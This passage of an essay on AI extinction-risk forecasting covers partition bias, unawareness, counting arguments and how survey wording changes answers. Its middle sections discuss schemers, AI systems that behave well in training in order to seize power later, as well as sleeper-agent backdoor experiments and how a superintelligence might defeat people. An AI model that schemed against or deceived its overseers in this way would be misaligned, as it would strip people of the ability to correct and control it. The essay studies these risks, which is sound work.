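| Four kinds of catastrophe, one kind of survival | 80% | 45% |

This may explain part of the fault-tree result. An equal share for "all other problems" is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so the estimate could rise even if people gave no thought to what was missing. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, also found support for this bias. But the effect varied more with context than the researchers expected, so its size in a survey about AI would be hard to predict.

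In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem he called good-story bias. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction, so a future that makes a good story can seem more realistic than it is. Films often show heroes fighting an army of robots, but rarely show everyone dying suddenly with no enemy to fight. Bostrom suggested giving less credence to dramatic scenarios and more to dull ones, and thought this might raise the estimate of total risk.

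People's estimates of everyday dangers are biased in the same way. Slovic and colleagues found that Americans judged homicides to be about as common as deaths from stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers printed roughly three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, even though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause killed closely followed the newspapers' coverage. The coverage may have misled readers, but newspapers may also print what readers already care about.

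Good-story bias could push an estimate of AI risk in either direction. Films make a robot uprising easy to imagine, but in most of them the humans win. People may overlook futures that would make dull films, such as one in which a government slowly hands its decisions to software, or a century in which AI is useful and nothing terrible happens.

A detailed story can also mislead people about how likely its ending is. A story in which an AI causes extinction by releasing a particular virus in a particular year must be less probable than extinction by AI in general, because it is only one of the ways extinction could happen. Readers who find the story gripping may overestimate the overall risk, while others may find one step absurd and dismiss the ending too.

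Detail is still useful. The students who saw the full fault tree had a better idea of why cars fail, and a description of a neglected route to extinction may correct an estimate that was too low. The safest approach is to describe catastrophe and survival in equal detail, but nobody has a unit for measuring detail. "Humanity bans the technology" can count as one way to survive, or as a dozen if the writer describes each government that might propose the ban.

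### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecaster can complete any list of AI futures by adding a catch-all, "anything else", which covers everything that nobody has imagined. Forecasters need the catch-all because people have limited awareness, the term used in *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) for what other philosophers call unawareness. The book defines people as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without looking for more evidence or thinking further. The early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because they lacked the science to imagine it. Someone who forgets to consider their health when choosing a career is also unaware, but only temporarily.

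One example is a simplified version of a decision in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that might eat it. She allows for two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't and the money is wasted. She never considers that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest. In Australia the moth did destroy the cactus, but other introduced species turned out worse. More research on whether the moth would eat the cactus might have made her estimate more accurate without revealing the possibility she had missed.

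The consequences people overlook can also be good. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people considered imported coal a reasonable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson think hydropower was probably the right choice, partly because it does much less damage to the climate, which the people who chose it didn't know.

It is hard to put a probability on the catch-all because it doesn't describe anything in particular. A forecaster can ask how a terrorist would obtain a weapon, but can't ask how "anything else" would happen. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) reports that many philosophers have concluded that no probability for a catch-all can be justified. Some would give it an indefinite probability or none at all, and others would calculate probabilities only within the possibilities a person has thought of. A P(doom) calculated in this last way would be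 the probability of doom assuming the forecaster has thought of everything.

De Canson argues that there is no good reason to reject catch-alls. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book, thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. On her view, this person could already give a probability to the book being neither, and learning about short stories would let them divide up that existing possibility. This makes it legitimate to put a number on the catch-all, but a forecaster still has to choose the number.

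In some fields, data can help estimate how much a list leaves out. Suppose an ecologist has caught 100 butterflies, and five of them belong to species caught only once. A standard statistical rule then gives about a 5% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. The rule works because the butterflies are a sample of the actual population. A collection of doom scenarios is a sample of what writers have imagined, so the same calculation would at best estimate the chance that the next published scenario will be new.

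Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can expect to become aware of more possibilities, even though they can't predict which ones. Experience shows that some situations produce more surprises than others. Their example is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, since even its supporters admit that science can't yet predict its global consequences. Building a superintelligence would surely produce many surprises too, which is a reason not to give the catch-all a very small probability.

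How much the catch-all adds to P(doom) depends on both its probability and the share of its futures that end in catastrophe, because it includes unexpected rescues as well as unexpected disasters. If a forecaster gives it a 20% probability, it adds one percentage point when one in 20 of the unlisted futures ends in catastrophe, and ten points when half do.

### A route that entered the lists late

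Carlsmith's premises from 2021 leave out gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. Christiano sketched something similar in 2019, but the name became common only after a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025. A forecaster who looked only for attacks, accidents and rebellions could easily have missed it.

Suppose a forecaster who hadn't heard of gradual disempowerment gave 10% to an AI takeover, 5% to catastrophic misuse and 85% to neither. She then learns of it and gives it a 10% chance. One proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old probabilities in the same ratios. They would shrink to 9%, 4.5% and 76.5%, and her P(doom) would rise from 15% to 23.5%. But a future in which people slowly lose control involves neither a takeover nor misuse, so the 85% already included it. If she takes the whole 10% from there,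 her P(doom) rises to 25%.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that Reverse Bayesianism faces counterexamples and argues that we need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for the probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that far fewer constraints govern how people should respond to a new possibility than to new evidence. Two reasonable forecasters might therefore start with the same beliefs, read the same paper about a new route to extinction, and end up with different estimates.

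If the forecaster had already set aside 10% for catastrophes she hadn't thought of, she could move that 10% to gradual disempowerment and leave her total at 25%. A new scenario can justify raising P(doom) if it reveals a weakness in the world's defences. But someone whose P(doom) rises whenever anyone publishes a new scenario has probably been setting aside too little for catastrophes they haven't thought of.

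Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, includes gradual disempowerment alongside many other routes. It distinguishes four ways in which a catastrophe could begin: an AI system pursues the wrong goals, people use AI to cause harm, an organisation fails to manage it safely, or competition leads developers to deploy it too soon. These categories can overlap. If a company releases a system with the wrong goals to beat a rival, a resulting catastrophe would fit at least two of them, so a forecaster can't simply add up their probabilities.

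For routes that begin with a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki ask how the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it, and why they would fail to recover. Even an incomplete list of routes can improve safety, because blocking an essential step in a route reduces the risk from that route. Calculating P(doom) from the list is harder, because the total must also include the risk from routes that aren't listed.

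### Can the ending be predictable if the path isn't?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that forecasters don't need to list or sample every future, because some endings are easy to predict even when nobody can predict the path. A novice who plays a top chess engine can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. The novice can predict this without sampling the possible games, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people likewise can't know how a superintelligence would defeat them but should expect that it would.

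A novice playing a chess engine gains little by ruling out one of its possible attacks. The engine will respond to whatever the novice does, so thousands of different games all end with the novice losing. A superintelligence with its own goals could also change its plans when people resisted. If this argument is right, finding flaws in particular doom scenarios does little to reduce the risk.

Chess ratings show how confident such a forecast can be. Under the usual formula, a player rated 800 who faces an engine rated 3,600 has an expected score of

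1 / (1 + 10^(2,800/400))

or about one in ten million. Nobody has played enough of these games to check that exact figure, but people have a great deal of experience with chess engines and know what they are trying to do.

A chess engine tries to beat the novice, but an AI system's aims are uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that most goals a superintelligence might have would lead to a world without humans. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that control over resources could help an AI system achieve many different goals, but say it doesn't follow that every capable system must seek power or resist people's attempts to stop it.

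The starting position matters too. If the engine begins with only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, a decent club player will beat it. People start out owning the factories, power stations and weapons, as well as the computers an AI runs on. Greater intelligence might overcome the AI's disadvantage, especially since the real world allows far more kinds of move than chess does. But an AI may also have to wait for experiments, build equipment or persuade people to cooperate, and thinking faster doesn't remove all of those delays.

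Some AI systems might also help people detect and stop others, just as a chess novice advised by an engine as strong as the opponent could hope for a draw. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could trust such systems. Humanity can also choose not to build a superintelligence, which is what they recommend.

Checkmate has an exact definition, but even certain defeat by an AI wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, because the AI could get everything it wanted and leave some people alive. The chess comparison therefore supports a forecast of disempowerment more directly than a forecast of extinction. To predict extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that a superintelligence would use up the resources people need to live, or kill people to stop them from interfering.

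Suppose two forecasters agree that extinction is 95% likely if a superintelligence with conflicting goals is free to act. One thinks there is a 90% chance that this situation will arise, which gives an 86% risk of extinction by this route. The other puts the chance at 10%, which gives a risk of 9.5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine only because they disagree about how likely the situation is to arise.

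Optimists can use the same form of argument. A forecaster in 1900 couldn't have listed the jobs that farm workers' grandchildren would do once tractors had replaced most farm labor, but would have been right to expect that most of the grandchildren would find work. An optimist might similarly say that people will adapt to AI in ways nobody can foresee. To decide whether advanced AI is more like the chess engine or the tractor, we would need to know whether it will, unlike a tractor, pursue its own goals even when people resist.

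## Does the size of the outcome space make doom more likely?

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most possible goals lead to a world without humans invites a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because it covers most of the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post critical of such arguments, describes one that runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals.
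2. Humanity would survive under only a tiny share of them.
3. Nobody has a good reason to believe that training strongly favours that share.
4. The AI will therefore probably have a goal under which everyone dies.

The second step is plausible because goals that leave no room for people are easy to invent. An AI whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, or to find prime numbers, could use any amount of land and electricity.

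Counting can also make extinction look almost impossible. If the world's population in 2100 could be any whole number from zero to 10 billion, and each number were equally likely, the probability of extinction would be about one in ten billion, because only one of those numbers is zero. A sceptic who doesn't take that figure literally could still argue that extinction should start with a low probability because it is one specific outcome among many.

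The argument for doom is based on counting the goals an AI might have, while the sceptic counts the states the world might end up in. A million different goals could all lead to human extinction, and an AI with a single goal could leave anywhere between one person and 10 billion alive. Neither count gives a probability unless the possibilities counted are equally likely.

### When are cases equally likely?

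The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. It correctly gives each face of a six-sided die a probability of one in six. But Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that people make dice so that each face is equally likely. If we divided a die's possible resting positions by angle instead of by face, the principle would imply that dice often balance on a corner.

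The answer therefore depends on how we divide the possible outcomes into cases. With two cases, doom or no doom, the principle gives a 50% chance of doom. Suppose we use four cases instead: nobody builds a superintelligence, somebody builds one that obeys people, somebody builds one that ignores people, or somebody builds one that kills everyone. The chance of doom is now 25%. If we then split "obeys people" into obeying a government, a company or the public, it falls to 17%, although we have learned nothing about AI.

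People do something similar without noticing. In one experiment on partitions, the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about the coming week's weather. Some estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, a wording that suggests two cases, Sunday or not. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases, one for each day. The questions mean the same thing, but answers to the first leaned towards one in two and answers to the second towards one in seven. Someone who feels that 50% is a neutral starting point for doom may be thinking of only two cases.

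Choosing a finer partition doesn't help with continuous quantities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides of half a foot or less is 1/2. A cube with half-foot sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so the same probability is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

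Forecasters can run into the same problem when they estimate how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it will take between one and ten years, and thinks that anything under two years would leave too little time to prepare. If every duration is equally likely, the chance of a transition that fast is 11%. But the forecaster could just as well describe the transition by its speed, which would be between 10% and 100% of the distance per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that the transition takes under two years is 56%.

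*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses an older puzzle, from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

- If we join two random points on the edge, it is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
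- If we pick a random point anywhere in the circle as the middle of the line, it is 1/4.

Each answer is correct for its own method, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies the method. The post compares this to a map projection that makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa. Describing a complicated AI system only by its goal is also a projection, and may make some possibilities look much larger than they are.

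The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing between the methods by looking for symmetries. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, for instance, so the answer shouldn't change if we enlarge or move the circle, and only 1/2 meets this condition. It is hard to see what the equivalent symmetry would be for an AI system's goals.

Still, abandoning the principle completely would be strange. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith asks them to imagine a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Without other evidence, a probability of about 0.1% that any given resident is the murderer seems reasonable, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. The principle works here because the residents are separate people, each of whom could have committed the crime. Goals can't be counted this way, because "help people" could be one goal or a million slightly different ones.

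In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man called Bob went out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others. It seems reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food, because 1,000 Chinese restaurants couldn't stay in business unless many residents ate at them. The number of goals we can imagine provides no comparable evidence about how often training produces each one.

### Are there more ways to be a schemer?

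*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a counting argument about one route to catastrophe. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later to pursue a goal of its own. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. An AI that wants to calculate pi for a million years and one that wants to cover Mars with statues both have a reason to please their trainers now. An AI that isn't scheming will do well in training only if its goal is closely related to what the trainers reward. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore do well in training.

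The conclusion of the strict version of the argument is that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version. He argues only that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives the right answers to a set of examples. Suppose we train a network on ten photographs to tell cats from dogs, and then show it ten more. There are 1,024 ways to label the new photographs, and only 11 get nine or more right. If all were equally likely, the network would on average do no better than guessing. A network that gets its training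 examples right and new ones wrong has overfitted. Before deep learning, researchers commonly expected any model with more parameters than examples to overfit.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments that trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of ways to answer all the other problems has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those ways that get even half the answers right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add. Making a network wider usually improves its performance on new examples, even though a wider network can represent more wrong functions.

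Ordinary training avoids functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, even though networks can represent them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues tested this by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on new examples. They found networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would get 50%. Some had parameters quite close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% right.

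This is a strong objection to treating every possible behaviour as equally likely, but much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith compares it to learning that Bob played golf last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Bob evidently doesn't choose his leisure activities at random, but knowing that barely helps us guess where he ate. Engineers can also see when a network overfits and have spent decades finding methods that prevent it, whereas a successful schemer would pass their tests.

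Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability can't justify such a low one, so they also need evidence that training works against schemers. They argue briefly that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer, however, would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but they would need much more of it to justify an estimate of 0.1%.

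Belrose and Pope also doubt that we should be counting goals at all. The counting argument is most natural if an AI system has something like a slot that can hold any goal, and separate machinery for pursuing the goal in that slot. They think training is more likely to produce a collection of habits suited to particular situations, which people may then summarise as a goal.

Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, according to a program trained on past cases. We might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searched far more plans, it would probably find ones that exploit the program's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The goal-counting argument for doom applies only to systems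 that pursue goals. Carlsmith replies that his estimate is for such systems, and that whether future systems will pursue goals is a separate question.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, agrees that counting behaviours leads to the false prediction that neural networks will overfit. In his comments on the essay, he argues that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead, because many different programs can behave in exactly the same way and each one has to be counted.

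Suppose a program consists of 100 bits, and we want it to fit some points that lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line needs 20 particular bits and ignores the other 80, so there are 2⁸⁰ such programs. A program that memorises the points needs 60 particular bits, and the other 40 determine what it does everywhere else. There are only 2⁴⁰ of these, although their behaviour varies far more. If we chose programs at random, we would get one that draws the line about a trillion times as often as one that memorises the points. Counting programs this way leads to the correct prediction that learning will generalise.

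Hubinger applies the same reasoning to schemers. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify a goal that makes an AI system well behaved, but only 20 bits to specify that the system has some long-term goal. The other 10 bits can then take any value, because any long-term goal would lead the system to scheme. Schemers therefore outnumber well-behaved systems by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one, and a system chosen at random from the two groups would be a schemer 99.9% of the time.

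These numbers are only illustrations, but the conclusion is very sensitive to them. Swapping the 20 and the 30 lowers the chance of a schemer to 0.1%. The difference of ten bits is little more than a computer uses to store one letter of the alphabet. Hubinger thinks the long-term goal is probably easier to specify, but acknowledges that others could dispute this. The calculation also includes only one kind of well-behaved system, although several harmless goals might do equally well in training.

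Belrose objects that this is no longer a principle of indifference, because it makes short programs more likely than long ones, which is a substantial assumption about the world. She also sees no reason to expect arguments about random programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger says he would be happy to count the possible settings of a real network's parameters instead, but thinks researchers don't yet understand them well enough. By this point, both sides accept that a useful count must reflect what training tends to produce, but they disagree about what that is.

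Hubinger considers experiments more promising. He points to his team's work on "sleeper agents", language models they deliberately trained to behave badly when given a particular signal. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence that training might fail to remove scheming once it exists. But a critic in the same discussion pointed out that the result is little evidence of whether scheming would arise on its own, because the researchers had trained the bad behaviour in.

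### Can training tell the goals apart?

One reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that evidence can identify the right answer no matter how many wrong answers are possible. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though most numbers between 0% and 100% are not close to 60%.

The same reader cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in random places in just a few percent of the training games fixed this. Countless strange goals would still have fitted all the training games, but the AI learned the intended one.

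The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this wouldn't work on a system able to scheme. Moving the coin helps because an AI that runs to the right then misses it and scores badly. A schemer that wanted something else would still collect the coin, because it would know its trainers wanted it to. A schemer with any long-term goal could therefore behave perfectly in training. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide almost no evidence of doom from systems that can't scheme, and he isn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about current language models.

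Byrnes is right that rewards alone can't distinguish a skilled schemer from an honest system. But training scores couldn't distinguish Goldstein's bad networks from good ones either, and ordinary training still produced the good ones. When several networks score equally well, something about the training process must make some more likely than others. The disagreement is about whether that tendency also favours honest goals. If it favours simplicity, training could produce an honest system or a schemer, depending on which is simpler for a real network to learn.

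### How much weight does each outcome get?

Suppose there are N bad goals for every good one, and training makes each good goal k times as likely as each bad one. The probability of a bad goal is then

N / (N + k)

A counting argument gives a value for N and assumes k is small. The table shows the results when there are a million bad goals for every good one.

| How much training favours each good goal (k) | Probability of a bad goal |
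|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 99% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
| 100 million times | 1% |

A factor of 100 million is small compared with the one needed in the addition example. For a network to be likely to get most sums right, training must favour each good function over each bad one by a factor with more than 100 million digits. Training can therefore outweigh an enormous number of bad functions, but we can't tell from that number whether it will.

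In a 2026 comment below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a defender of counting arguments suggested that a superintelligent neural network with random parameters might have a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. He raised this to about 20% after allowing for training on human writing, and to perhaps 50% after allowing for further training. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind. His final answer depends almost entirely on his view of training, and he could easily have reached the same 50% if he had started from one in a million.

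His main defence of counting was that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable description of the possibilities, and that making them common would require adding very specific information. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Legs are still common among intelligent animals because evolution favours them. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that similarly favours sparing humans.

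Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution couldn't have produced working proteins because almost all possible sequences of amino acids are useless. The comparison is fair to arguments that treat training as a random draw, but not to Hubinger, who tries to account for what training favours. Natural selection also differs from AI training in having no overseer to deceive.

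According to the 2026 post, counting arguments provide some evidence, but they should change our minds less the further they are from how developers train AI systems. This seems right. If good goals are rare, developers can't expect to hit one by accident, so it is reasonable to ask why their methods would succeed. But we can't infer from the rarity of good goals how likely those methods are to fail.

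Both the argument for doom and the sceptic's reply need a probability measure, a rule that divides a total weight of 1 across the outcome space. Belrose has asked people who call the space of possible minds enormous how they found a measure on it that isn't arbitrary. She suggests that systems trained on similar data might develop similar concepts and values, much as unrelated animals have evolved similar features. If so, a few goals could have most of the weight, even if many others are possible. The sceptic who counts futures must also explain why a world without people should get no more weight than a world with any one exact population.

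For AI, forecasters have to base the weight of each outcome on how people train and use the systems. Researchers could train many systems with different data and rewards, as Langosco and colleagues did on a small scale, and record which goals the systems learn. They would also have to consider which systems companies release, what those systems are allowed to control and how closely people watch them, because an AI with a bad goal and no access to anything important may never harm anyone. The experiments would use systems too weak to take over, so a forecaster would still have to judge how far the results apply to a system that could.

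## Do the wording and format of the question change the answer?

No experiment can yet supply the weights needed to calculate the probability of doom, so many published figures come from asking people. They have to turn a vague belief into a number, and how the question is asked can influence the number they choose. In one survey, changing the question's format lowered the typical answer by a factor of more than half a million.

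### Percentages or odds

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a companion survey of the public, in which 912 college graduates estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and the probability that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of how likely various events are, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

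| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A difference this large can reverse a decision. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who accepts a risk of at most 0.28%, would build the AI if the risk were 1 in 30 million but not if it were 2%.

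Including examples doesn't in itself make the lower answers more believable. At a constant yearly rate, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean one extinction in more than a billion years. Natural causes alone seem to end a species after about a million years, so the 1-in-15-million answer, which covers all causes, is probably at least 1,000 times too low, though that doesn't make the 5% answer correct.

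People's views on how dangerous AI is compared with other threats changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. Perhaps they had some idea of how dangerous AI is relative to pandemics or nuclear war, but very little idea of how likely any of these is to kill everyone.

### Was it the odds or the examples?

The organisers changed two things at once, so nobody can tell which one lowered the answers. The odds format might have done it, because people mostly see odds for rare events such as winning a lottery. They see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where anything from 5% to 95% is normal. Calling extinction a 0.1% risk can sound dismissive, while the equivalent "one in a thousand" can sound alarming.

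The examples might also have changed the answers. Someone who has just read that a newborn has a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president may give a probability of extinction near that figure. Or the examples may have taught people what small probabilities mean, in which case their second answers would be closer to what they had believed all along. People were also answering for a second time, and may have thought about the question in between.

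A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. Both groups that saw the examples would give tiny answers if the examples were responsible, and both groups that used odds would if the format were responsible. Varying the examples would also help. One proposal is to show some people rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning, and others common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

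Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee personally expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

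This is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by AI. If a change of format halved that to 1.5%, few conclusions would change. If it cut the figure by a factor of 1,000, which is still far less than the effect on the public, the median would be about 1 in 33,000.

### Four questions for AI researchers

The evidence on how wording affects experts is better. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the project's October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) gives the response rate as 15%.

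Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Each version named a cause and asked for the probability that it would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version also set a deadline of 100 years.

Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines would exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

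| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Catastrophe caused by "future AI advances" within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

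A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also one caused by advances in AI, so the probability in the second row shouldn't be higher than the one in the first. Yet the second median is twice the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning loss of control may have made catastrophe easier to imagine, much as detailed descriptions did in the experiments on support theory.

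But the doubling exaggerates the difference. If most researchers pick round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can jump from one to the other once slightly more than half of them give at least 10%. The share who did so rose by only four percentage points, from 47% to 51%, which could be chance in samples of this size. The 100-year deadline lowered that share by six points, which is less likely to be chance and makes sense if some researchers expect part of the danger to come later.

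The discrepancy is larger in the means, which were 16.2% for the general question and 9% for the long-run question. The long-run question should, if anything, have produced higher answers, because it assumes that very capable machines will arrive, and disasters other than extinction could also count as extremely bad. The difference can't be due to who took part, because nearly everyone who answered the general question also answered the long-run one.

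One possible explanation is that people tend to split probability equally between the options, which would pull answers towards 20% when there are five outcomes and towards 50% when people consider only whether a catastrophe will happen. Some researchers may also think that AI could cause a catastrophe before it can do every task, or that permanent disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad.

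Readers can easily lose track of such details when others repeat the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as the risk of extinction within 100 years, although the question covered extinction or disempowerment.

Wording explains little of the disagreement among AI researchers, because even answers to the same general question were spread over most of the scale. However, AI Impacts varied only the cause, the deadline and how the outcomes were divided up, so we can't tell from its comparisons what the researchers would have said if they had answered in odds.

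### Asking for a date instead of a probability

Format had a much clearer effect on the same researchers' predictions of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Half gave the number of years until its arrival would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. According to Grace and colleagues, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. A researcher with definite beliefs would give matching answers in both formats.

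The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because before answering the occupations question, researchers had to predict when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

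The choice of forecast can also change a P(doom). Suppose advanced AI, once it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The tasks forecast gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047, so the risk from systems that arrive by then is 5%. The occupations forecast gives a chance of arrival above 10% by 2037 but below 50% by 2047, so the risk by 2047 is between 1% and 5%.

The format of a question can therefore change AI experts' answers, even on their own subject. A twofold difference in years doesn't show how much their probabilities of extinction would change, but it is a reason to give experts the test that uses odds instead of assuming that expertise protects them from the effect.

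### Did researchers' concern double in a year?

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people, and 2,052 of them, or 10%, responded. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the extinction figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

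The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 46.5% in 2023, calculated from the figures in the table. Concern probably rose a little, and the median doubled because the share giving at least 10% happened to pass one half.

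The spread of answers is more informative than either average. Hanania gives the lower quartile of the 2024 answers as 1% and the upper quartile as 25%, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 25.

Answers can also differ as much between years as between wordings. On the long-run question, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although AI Impacts hadn't changed the question. The 2022 survey was smaller and covered only two conferences, but in 2023 researchers from those conferences held similar views to the others.

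Surveys are harder to compare when both the question and the people change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, the question included an extra remark about "unimpeded" development, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. People also picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing their own numbers.

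Asking people to choose from ranges can by itself change the average answer. If the lowest range were 0–20% and the analysts used its midpoint, they would count someone who believed the risk was 0.1% as answering 10%. Nobody can tell how much the ranges affected the Harvard result, because no similar audience answered the question without them.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that people start from and then adjust too little. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

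Anchoring could have affected both halves of the tournament's public survey. The rare events in the follow-up are obvious anchors, but the percentage format may also have anchored answers, because people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99 more easily than 0.0001. If so, the 2% answer was no more neutral than the 1 in 30 million answer.

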